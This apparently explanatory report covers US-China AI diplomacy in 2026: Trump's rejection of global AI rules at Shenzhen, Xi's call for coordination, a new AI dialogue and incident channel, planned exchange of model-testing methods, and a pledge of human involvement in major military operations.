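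In Shenzhen on November 19, President Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks, and in July he had asked for shared rules and technical standards. Xi risks little by taking this position while the United States refuses global rules, so it is weak evidence of what China would accept.

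The United States and China have made more progress on narrow questions. Their leaders met three times in the year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and then Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In Washington they set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which both governments confirmed in nearly identical words (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

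Shared testing methods would be the most useful of these for licensing, because neither country will trust the other's license without knowing how the other tests. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements had not explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

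After the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to EconoTimes, China mentioned no specific safety mechanism in its published account. The promise would be very hard to verify, because an inspector can't tell by examining a weapon or data center whether a person will make the final decision.

None of these contacts commits either country to restrain its own developers. The American rule on rented chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
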